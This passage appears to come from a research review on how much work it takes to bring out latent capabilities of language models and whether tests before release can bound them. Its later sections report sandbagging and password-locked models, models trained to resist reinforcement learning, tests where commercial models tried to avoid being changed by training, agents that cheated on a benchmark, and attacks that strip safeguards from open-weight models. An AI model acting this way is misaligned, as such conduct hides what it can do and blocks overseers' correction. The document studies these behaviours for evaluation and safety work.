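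A bigger obstacle is that the assessor needs training and test questions for the dangerous task, with correct answers. Multiple-choice questions about biology are easy to score but test only knowledge. A set of worked solutions to the real task would be a better basis for the measurement, but it would be expensive to make and dangerous if it leaked, since an attacker could use it to bring out the skill. Long answers are also harder to score. A program can be written correctly in many ways, so a model's loss on one version partly reflects whether it would have used the same variable names.

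The formula also leaves out some of the information a model receives. In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob already has the questions, so nothing in them counts toward EDL. If each question comes with a page of reference material, the model may learn from that page without adding to EDL, and the skill will look more latent than it was. Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning and haven't extended EDL to reinforcement learning, where there may be no correct answer to encode.

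### A high EDL does not rule out a cheaper route

If a model does well on new questions after absorbing very few bits from its training answers, most of the skill was probably there already. A high EDL is much weaker evidence that the skill was absent, because it measures how much information the model took in under one method with one dataset, and someone may find a better method.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how short a computer program can be and still make a given model reach a given score. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of trained parameters, and its length in bits allows these methods to be compared on the same scale. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school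 mathematics problems. Without such a program, none of the three base models they tested scored above 29.6%.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. Any working program sets an upper limit on the minimum length, but a shorter one may exist even if a search fails to find it. In general, prompts gave the shortest programs, training examples gave better scores at medium lengths, and trained parameters were best only when the program could be long. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods would overestimate the minimum length for some target scores.

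A latent capability can look absent when researchers try only one method of eliciting it, as happened with mathematical reasoning. Earlier researchers trained only a model's output layer, got poor results on GSM8K, and concluded that reasoning takes more than superficial changes to a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied that method to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and found that other methods gave higher scores with shorter programs.

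The length of the program needed to bring out a skill also changes as a developer continues to train a model. The 7-billion-parameter base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After the developer's post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits had little effect. Some of that reduction may come from the post-training data, which included the GSM8K training problems. Even so, an assessor who had measured only the base model would have had a poor idea of how short a program could bring out the same skill in the released version.

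Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to open-weight releases. An assessor would measure how much shorter the shortest program for a dangerous task becomes when it can use the model. If the difference is small, releasing the weights doesn't make the task much easier. But nobody has a practical way to estimate the length of the shortest program that works without the model.

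### Where to draw the line

EDL and program length are both continuous scales, and neither sets a point at which a skill stops being latent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, counts a skill as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training. By that definition, a skill that appears after one training example is absent. The programming skill in *The Elicitation Game* is also absent, because only fine-tuning could reveal it, even though the researchers knew the model had it. A risk assessment that used this definition would miss some skills that take very little training to bring out.

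Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define the line by budget instead. They ask what a model can produce with a limited amount of sampling, searching and training, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text and so could eventually produce almost any answer. Some behaviors appear in ordinary use, some appear only after many attempts, and others require a long series of individually unlikely steps. Training that makes behaviors within the budget more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new ones within the budget is creation. Li and Liu offer this as a way of thinking about the problem rather than as a single method of measuring it. It suits risk assessment because the assessor can use the budget of the attackers in the threat model, so the same skill may count as latent for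 a state but absent for a small criminal group.

A budget has to cover computation as well as information. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that a system can have enough information to work out an answer and still need a great deal of work to produce it. EDL doesn't measure that work. A model might absorb 2 bits from one example after a single update or after thousands, and EDL would be the same if the final loss were the same, even though an attacker would have to pay to run every update.

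## How little does it take to surface a latent capability, and who can do it?

To bring out a latent capability, a person needs either worked examples or problems that a computer can grade, money for computing time, and knowledge of how to train a model. In mathematics, researchers have cut the number of examples needed to a few dozen and the cost of computing to about $20. AI agents can now do some of the work that would otherwise need an expert.

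### A thousand worked solutions, then 29

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model that already followed instructions, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are common in AI data centers, or about 6.9 GPU-hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the run would cost $17 to $21. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) estimates a few tens of dollars.

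Before the training, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. Afterward it solved 15, and it solved 17 when software added the word "Wait" to its working to keep it from finishing too early. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, its score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on their full pool of 59,000 examples, which took 394 GPU-hours (roughly $1,000 to $1,200 at the same prices), but it solved only one more AIME problem than the one trained on 1,000. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on 800,000 examples, and it reached 72.6%. The 1,000 examples therefore produced about half of the gain that DeepSeek got from 800 times as many.

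The $20 doesn't include preparing the data. The researchers collected 59,000 questions from 16 sources, had Gemini answer them all, and ran two other models on them to find out which were hard. The selection seems to have mattered, since a model trained on 1,000 random examples from the pool solved 11 AIME problems instead of 15, though that is a small difference on a 30-problem test. They published the chosen examples, so anyone who repeats the training can skip this work, but an attacker would need an equivalent set for a dangerous task.

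The researchers graded the 1,000 training solutions and found that only 53.6% reached the right answer. A model seems unlikely to learn much new mathematics from examples that are wrong nearly half the time, and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the training activated an ability the model already had. Yang, one of the coauthors, later went further in *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), which argues that the reasoning must already have been present in the pretrained weights, and that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining never supplied. The experiment can't establish this stronger claim because it didn't start from a base model.

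*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* recovered substantial reasoning performance in the same 32-billion-parameter model using only 29 worked solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1.

### Thirteen parameters

Another way to test how much a model has to change is to limit how many of its parameters can be trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how much of the performance gap between a base model and its fully fine-tuned version can be closed under such a limit. If the base model scores 20% and full fine-tuning brings it to 80%, a restricted version that scores 50% has closed half the gap. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The pattern held across several types of task, model sizes and model families. Choosing the parameters carefully instead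 of at random might reduce the number needed.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, combined a similar limit with reinforcement learning. Ordinary LoRA can't be made this small, because even its smallest setting trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. Their version, TinyLoRA, replaces each table of weights *W* with

*W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

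*U*, Σ and *V* come from *W* and describe its strongest patterns, and the *P* matrices are random. All of these stay fixed while training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, which control how the patterns are mixed. Every layer of the model can share the same few numbers.

Training 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K from 76% to 91%, within 5% of what full fine-tuning achieved. Each number takes 16 bits, so the whole change fits in 26 bytes. The method also uses random matrices, but these were fixed in advance and contain nothing about mathematics. Nearly everything the model needed to solve the extra problems must therefore have been in its weights already.

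Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues think this is because supervised training pushes a model to imitate every detail of an example, including irrelevant wording, while the only feedback in RL is whether each attempt was right.

They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics questions.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
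|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Before training, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K here and 76% in the first experiment. The higher figure comes from other researchers, who probably used a different prompt or marked the answers differently. The score after training 13 parameters is less than four points above 88.2%. The six-test average is better evidence, since training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning and training 196 produced 87%.

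Finding a small change to the weights can still take a lot of computing. The model attempted each of 7,500 GSM8K problems four times in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Once someone has found the 13 numbers, though, they can text them to anyone who has the same model, software and random matrices.

### Guessing at random

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a model, adding a little random noise to all the weights of each copy instead of training it conventionally. They tested every copy on a small set of problems, kept the best ones, usually 50, and had them vote on the answer to each new question.

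This can work only if useful variants are common near the original weights. Gan and Isola define the density of these variants as the probability that a random change to the weights raises the score by at least a chosen margin. If one change in 200 adds five points, 1,000 guesses will include about five such changes. The density is practically zero for a model with random, untrained weights. For large pretrained models, it was high enough that random guessing matched or beat standard RL methods in most of their comparisons, which covered mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. In one run, 200 GPUs took 3.2 minutes (about 11 GPU-hours) to bring a 7-billion-parameter model to 70% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target.

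Part of the improvement was superficial. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from questions where the original model had the right answer but wrote it in a form the marking software rejected. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Voting among 50 copies also contributed a lot, and a single copy did much worse. However, Gan and Isola trained one model to imitate the group, using about 2% of the compute the search needed. That brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 58.8% to 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for the voting group.

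A model can evidently have better versions of itself nearby even if no one meant to hide them. The method also improved the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, whose training data and methods are public and include nothing designed to suppress performance.

The variants that did best on one task tended to do worse on others. A developer who wants a good general assistant would reject most of them, but an attacker who needs one skill can accept worse performance on other tasks. The search also needs only problems and a way to mark the answers, not worked solutions.

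### Larger models need less

Training on the 29 solutions that helped the 32-billion-parameter model gave the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions small gains or made them worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of solutions they had not trained on. They apparently learned what a solution looks like without getting much better at solving problems.

One possible explanation is that a larger model has more parameters to train. To check this, *Scale-Dependent Elicitation* trained only a LoRA correction to the 32-billion-parameter model, with about 10 million parameters, or 0.03% as many as the full model. The model still improved substantially.

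Morris and colleagues found the same trend in their own experiments. The larger the Qwen2.5 model, the fewer parameters they had to train to reach 95% of its best performance, even in absolute numbers. Gan and Isola found that the density of useful variants rose steadily from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Random guessing did not improve a 0.1-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, and began to produce large gains at around 1.5 billion parameters.

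A likely reason is that larger models pick up more skills in pretraining, so later training only has to select the right one. If so, tests on a small model could be misleading about larger models in the same family, because the same 29 examples that reveal nothing in the small model might reveal a great deal in a larger one. If a model ten times the size needs ten times as much computing per example but only one-thirtieth as many examples, this later training takes two-thirds less computing in total.

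But the hidden part of a model's ability doesn't always grow with size. On Countdown, the relative benefit of random guessing shrank among the largest models Gan and Isola tested, because the original models were already doing well. Similarly, a model that its developer trained to reason before release already has much of the gain that *s1* found. The concern is therefore greatest for tasks that a large model still fails in ordinary tests. The experiments above stopped at 32 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models are many times bigger.

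### Why a dangerous skill might take more

Most of these experiments used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. Some of the skill that 29 examples or 13 parameters brought out may have come from that post-training, so the results are weak evidence about what pretraining alone supplies. Better evidence comes from the OLMo result and from the work on randomly chosen parameters, which compared base models with fully fine-tuned ones. Whether a skill came from pretraining or post-training matters less for someone assessing a release, since outsiders will start from whatever weights the developer publishes.

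The worked solutions in *s1* and the 29-example experiment came from stronger models, so they could have taught the weaker model something new. Twenty-nine examples can't teach much mathematics, but they might teach useful habits, such as checking an answer before giving it. An attacker might struggle to get comparable solutions to a dangerous task, because a closed model with good safeguards should refuse to write them. RL and random guessing don't need worked solutions where software can mark the answers, as it often can in hacking. Training on a stronger model's outputs can also add hazardous skills that the weaker model lacked.

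School mathematics is also unusually common in pretraining data. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen problems like those in GSM8K, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. If a model has memorized similar problems, a tiny change may be enough to make it recall them. By contrast, developers can filter hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and in the experiments with artificial word problems, RL failed to extend a skill to settings the model had hardly seen. Morris and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to other fields. Among these experiments, the GPQA test in *s1* comes closest to the sciences of concern, and the improvement there was much smaller than in mathematics.

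Finally, an AIME answer is a single whole number, while a cyberattack may take dozens of steps, most of which have to work. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 50-step operation only about 8% of the time (0.95^50). At 99% per step, it would succeed about 61% of the time. Even modest elicitation could therefore greatly improve a model's chances of completing a long operation, but nobody has shown that a few dozen examples can produce that reliability. Gan and Isola's voting method wouldn't help directly, since it needs short answers that can be tallied across several copies of a model.

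### Who can do it

The developer is in the best position to bring out a latent capability because it has the training data and computing power and can start before anyone else has access.

Customers of fine-tuning services can do some of the same work. With a closed model, the developer runs the training, so it can inspect the customer's examples and test the result before giving access. Other companies train open-weight models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, advertises supervised fine-tuning and RL for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The customer writes the training program and owns the resulting model, while the company runs the hardware. This removes much of the hardware barrier for very large models, though the company could still watch for misuse.

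Anyone with suitable hardware, rented or owned, can train an open-weight model privately, and the model's built-in safeguards offer little protection. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reported that researchers could bypass the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such safeguards conceal. It gave models from the Llama 3 family a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and separately recorded how often each model complied with dangerous requests. Multiplying the test score by the compliance rate gives a rough index of what a malicious user could get from the model. The safety gap is the difference in this index with and without the safeguards.

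Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, so their index stayed below 0.05, but the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%. It hardly changed accuracy on the knowledge test, which rose with model size from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. At 95% compliance, those scores would give an index of 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. The gap between the index with and without safeguards widened with size, and a test of the original models would have shown almost none of that growth. Qwen2.5 models followed the same pattern.

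The index is crude. If the test has four options per question, a model that guesses at random and complies 95% of the time would still score 0.24. The knowledge questions are also harmless in themselves, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do worse on the dangerous ones. But they didn't try to raise the models' accuracy, so their gap measures what refusals conceal and excludes any skill that a model has but doesn't show on the knowledge test.

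### Agents that do the training

Expertise has been another barrier, since someone has to choose the data, write the training program and fix it when it fails. Rank and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do this alone. In their benchmark, an agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and has to raise the model's score on one test. It has internet access and ten hours on a single H100 (up to $30 of computing time), but no starter code, training data or human help.

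In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing short Python functions. It found a public dataset and began training on 203,000 examples, but training timed out after almost six hours. Claude then cut the training set to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and used the remaining time for a slightly longer training run. Gemma's score rose from zero to 37.3%, and Claude's own usage cost $4.62.

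The benchmark averages scores across four base models and seven tests. The best results were much higher by November 2026 than when the benchmark appeared in March.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, question only | 7.5% |
| Base models, with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Best agent, March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 | 36.2% |
| *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | 39.0% |
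| Developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a team of agents that picks methods from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time, so that it can tell what helped. The agents run on GLM-5.2, which belongs to a family that Together AI lists among its open models. If an attacker uses their own hardware to run both the agent and the model it is training, no provider can notice the work or refuse to do it.

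Adding a few examples to the prompt produces about two-thirds of the best agent's gain in March, and about one-third of *TrainExplorer*'s. Much of the early progress therefore consisted of getting base models to answer in the right form. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had post-trained. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect cheating and gave any run that involved it the base model's score.

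AI agents can already beat developers at post-training a model for a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model must write correctly formatted commands for software tools. Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, and Rank and colleagues note that official post-training typically takes thousands of GPU-hours.

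This also helps explain why Lambert (2026), in the Cornell University talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warned that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. An attacker may need only one particular skill, and bringing that out can become less expensive even as producing a model that is good at everything becomes more so.

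The agents' results differ greatly between skills. *TrainExplorer* raised the average function-calling score from 1.5% to 92%, above the developers' 85%. On AIME problems it reached 11.4%, compared with 29.2% for the developers' versions, and on graduate-level science questions it reached 31.8%, where random guessing would get 25%. An amateur with such an agent could probably bring out a skill that depends mainly on giving answers in the right form, but would have much less success with difficult scientific reasoning, at least in models this small.

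## Can a test before release ever give an upper bound?

A test before release can give an upper bound on what a particular group of people could get a model to do during a particular period, if the testers are at least as good at elicitation as that group. It can't give a bound that covers everyone at all later times. The limited bound may be enough for a developer that keeps its weights private, because the developer can retest the model when conditions change, but a developer that publishes its weights needs a bound that holds for as long as people keep copies.

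### Why failure proves less than success

If a model breaks into a practice network, evaluators know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and training they tried. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance, so they don't know how far its real limit is above their highest score. The gap can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, notes that on some tasks METR found much bigger differences between elicitation methods than between versions of the model.

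Models can also learn from material in their prompts. Suppose a model can do only four of the five steps in an attack, so evaluators record a failure. An attacker who pastes in a manual for the fifth step might get the model to complete all five without changing its weights. Barnett and Thiergart add that even a model that fails every step might succeed this way if it fails each one only narrowly.

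*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a formal version of the asymmetry. It describes a model by the inputs the model can tell apart. If a weak model can't distinguish a safe program from one with a certain flaw, it has to give the same answer for both, and an evaluator who knows the difference will notice. A stronger model that can distinguish the programs could still copy the weak model's answers exactly, and then nobody could tell the two models apart from their transcripts. Bad answers therefore don't show that a model is unable to draw a distinction, although good answers do show that it can.

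The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but a real model might not be able to work out what the weaker model would write, or might not tend to try. Mahran also counts a fine-tuned model as a different agent from the original, so the result leaves open whether training could stop the imitation. In practice, the result means that a developer can't argue from test behavior alone that a model lacks a skill, but also needs some reason to think the model was doing its best.

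*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concluded that tests were generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

### Testers as stand-ins for attackers

The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer argues that a developer can get a useful upper bound by narrowing the question to what the people it is worried about could do with the model. The developer finds testers who are at least as capable as those people. If the testers can't get a dangerous result out of the model, those people presumably can't either.

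In the earlier notation, *s* is the test score, *T* is the threshold, and *C* is the highest score anyone will ever get out of the weights. Let *C*ₐ be the highest score one group of attackers will get. If the testers are at least as good as that group, then *C*ₐ ≤ *s*. If *s* is also below *T*, then *C*ₐ < *T*, which is what safety requires for that group. This reasoning fails for *C* because "anyone" includes people who are better than the testers or will use methods that don't exist yet.

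Clymer gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and the typical contractor is probably more skilled than the typical terrorist. Because the argument compares labor and skills, a developer can support it with ordinary facts such as the team's size, experience, working hours and computing power.

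Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for misuse, but in 2024 they thought it very unlikely that existing evaluations met the standard. They thought evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to compare. They also observe that a state with its own experts may have little reason to put much effort into a model no better than those experts, unless the model saves a lot of money or allows attacks on a much larger scale.

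Clymer calls this human-bounding elicitation, because the testers set a bound on what human adversaries can do. A different problem is that the model may behave differently in tests than in use. For instance, it might do badly on a hacking exercise that looks like an exam but well when a customer asks for the same work. Even highly skilled testers could miss this if nothing in their test triggers the better behavior. To deal with this, evaluators can use generalization-bounding elicitation, in which they replace the model with a version, usually a fine-tuned one, that should do at least as well in the test as the original would ever do in use.

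How well fine-tuning removes underperformance depends on how widespread the underperformance is. A general reluctance to discuss harmful subjects will show up in many training examples, so training a helpful-only model should remove most of it. Underperformance on a few important tasks is harder to remove, because the training may not include them. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training and five for the test. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being in the test set. The model would then fail the task, and the evaluators could mistake the failure for inability, even though the training had worked on everything it covered.

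### Why the deployment has to stay fixed

Clymer restricts the argument to stationary deployments, in which the model and its surroundings don't change. In practice, deployments change as people write better scaffolding and invent new ways to train models. The developer of a closed model can address this by treating the deployment as a series of short stationary periods and repeating the test for each one.

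For example, suppose the threshold is 50 tasks and a closed model solves 20 in January. In April someone publishes a better scaffold, and the model solves 45 when the testers use it, so the developer strengthens its monitoring. In July another new method raises the score to 55, and the developer restricts who can use the model. The January result only had to hold until April. Amateur attackers mostly depend on published research, which the testers can also read, so the testers can keep up with them.

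Retesting works only if the developer still controls the weights. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of leading models, and a thief could keep using a stolen model whatever a later test showed. Attackers may also be ahead of the developer between the publication of a new method and the next test.

If the weights are open, a July score of 55 may be a useful warning to people who defend computer networks, but everyone can keep the January model. The January score would be an upper bound only if the January testers had matched every later discovery. Clymer doubts that any developer can find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community.

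*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a study of how to govern AI that can be used for cyberattacks, bases its recommendations on the same difference. Companies that serve closed models should keep monitoring what their customers elicit, while companies that publish weights should do their elicitation testing before release because they will have no control afterward. The study also recommends giving independent evaluators the resources to do some of the elicitation, since no company can do all that outsiders will.

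### Fine-tuning as the strongest test

Testers have a better chance of matching later attackers if they train the model as well as prompt it. To measure how well training brings out hidden skills, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor programs of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and compared the results with the scores the password would have produced.

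On tasks with long answers, such as programs and worked mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorize.

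Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and often did so even when each area had its own password. However, demonstrations from a subject the researchers hadn't locked did little to restore performance in the locked subjects.

Fine-tuning recovered much less when the demonstrations were poor. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often far below their performance with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On one task, explaining the bug in a program, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

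Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining faults. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely got the answer right, so there were few correct answers to reward. Locked models that produced random text learned nothing.

*The Elicitation Game* repeated the exercise in 2025 with more methods and tougher models. Besides password locks, it used circuit breaking, which trains both a model's answers and its internal activity to be different when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning both brought out the hidden skill, but steering the model's internal activity did not. Only fine-tuning worked on the hardest programming models, so the researchers recommended it.

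The finding about steering held for about a year and a half. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that a password lock works like a switch with a threshold. Earlier steering pushed the model's activity in the right direction, but often not far enough to cross the threshold. The new method instead sets the activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. On multiple-choice questions, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest scores in 11 models of up to 32 billion parameters. It also closed 99% and 94% of the gap in two of the models that *The Elicitation Game* had released, but only 44% in another. On programming tasks, it worked on models specialized for code but was unreliable on a general one.

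If an evaluator in 2025 had tried steering without success and reported an upper bound, this method would have shown that bound to be wrong. But the method failed on circuit-broken models, and it needs a sample of the model's honest activity, which for the password-locked models was obtained by using the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) objects that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need to elicit anything. Its own method avoids the password by using a rough substitute for the honest sample.

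### Using weight changes to anticipate other attacks

A harsher test might cover attacks that haven't been invented yet, just as engineers test a bridge with more weight than it will carry in use. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each version had gone through unlearning, which here meant training intended to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the model's input and six that changed its weights or internal activity.

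On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack. For a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, contributed a private input attack that most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

The scores below are from a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which random guessing would get 25%.

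| Version of the model | No attack | Best input attack | Best attack on weights or activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |

Representation rerouting was used to make the circuit-broken models on which Le and colleagues' method failed. Here, a short round of fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points of the lost performance. No fine-tuning run used more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

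Che and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of what input attacks can achieve, one that usually errs on the high side. This is useful for a closed model whose users can only send it text. If a developer fine-tunes the model and its score stays low, a prompt probably won't raise it much. The estimate is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because attackers can also fine-tune it, and for more than 16 steps.

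Even for input attacks, the estimate can be too low. On the original model, the best input attack scored 75% and the best change to the weights or activity scored 71%, so tampering seems to have had no advantage when nothing had been suppressed. The 64 successes out of 65 also don't establish 98% reliability, because all the versions came from one small model and most were snapshots from the same eight kinds of training. Testing other models this way has since become easier, and *TamperBench* (2026) collects many such attacks and scoring methods in one toolkit.

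### Models that underperform deliberately

A model that deliberately underperforms makes the testers' job harder, because it may respond to their methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at AISI in which a blue team had to find such models among five prepared by a red team. The red team had trained two of the five to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to distract the blue team.

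In 160 hours of work, the blue team read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers and missing one sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Reading transcripts was least useful when the red team had taught a sandbagger to copy the outputs of a real weaker model, which is roughly what we would expect from Mahran's proof.

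Yet training on one correct demonstration from the test in question let the blue team restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so the team couldn't use it to identify the ones that were. A developer looking for an upper bound has less need to tell them apart, because an attacker could do the same training and the developer can therefore use the higher score either way.

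The demonstration had to come from a test on which the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Training on tests where the model was already doing its best did not remove the sandbagging elsewhere, and neither did training it not to refuse. Evaluators who train a general helpful-only model and do no further training could therefore miss sandbagging on a dangerous task.

A model can resist reinforcement learning (RL) more easily, because if it avoids the successful strategy on every attempt, there is nothing to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) trained 14-billion-parameter models to do this on purpose. One passed about 65% of the checks in a programming test under ordinary conditions but only about 20% when it saw signs of a safety evaluation, and RL hardly changed the lower figure. Another, which answered biology questions using a search tool, improved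 during RL on unmarked prompts but got worse on prompts marked as evaluations.

Supervised fine-tuning undid the resistance in both cases. It took 10 steps on the biology questions and about 100 on the programming test, where the demonstrations came from a model less than a third the size. Jang and colleagues used only that model's better answers, which may explain why a weaker teacher was good enough here but not in the password experiments. They also found that resisting RL was harder when the reward gave partial credit. If some attempts pass more checks than others, RL can reinforce the better ones even when none passes them all.

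These researchers built the resistance into their models, so the results don't show that ordinary models would behave this way. Jang and colleagues looked for similar resistance in leading commercial models by telling them different amounts about their supposed situation. Models told only that they were in RL training mostly answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. When the prompt also supplied a motive and a strategy for doing badly, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

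In another version, the models came across the information in files while working. An AI judge classified 23.3% of responses as attempts to avoid being changed by training when the files contained all the information, and 17.9% when they contained the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models are able to resist training but have little tendency to do so without prompting. Given the 17.9% figure, the second conclusion seems slightly too optimistic, although that figure depends on the judge having read the models' reasoning correctly.

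AISI's own review of the evidence in December 2025 was also fairly reassuring. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the institute found that models could underperform when asked to, but it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. The reassurance is limited because successful concealment would leave little evidence, and many new models have come out since.

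### What fine-tuning can still miss

Supervised fine-tuning depends on good demonstrations, which become scarcer as models improve. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that could discover kinds of software flaws that nobody has thought of, so no one could write the training examples. Clymer points out that a model's best way of doing a task may differ from a person's. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to work like the experts could make it perform worse.

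RL can find strategies that no person would demonstrate, but only if the model sometimes succeeds and evaluators can recognize the success. A failed attempt to elicit a skill is therefore most informative for tasks like finding a flaw in a program, and least informative for tasks like a month of laboratory work with an unfamiliar organism, where good demonstrations and quick scoring are both hard to get. If evaluators have only five demonstrations and the model needs 50, the attempt will fail and they won't know how close they came.

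Skills that researchers have hidden may also be easier to recover than those that are hidden naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at most of the tasks before locking them, so the skill may have been unusually easy to elicit. The lock depended only on a password, whereas a natural failure could depend on the context in more complicated ways. The weak models had also learned to imitate the strong ones, so RL had more partly successful attempts to reinforce than it might normally have.

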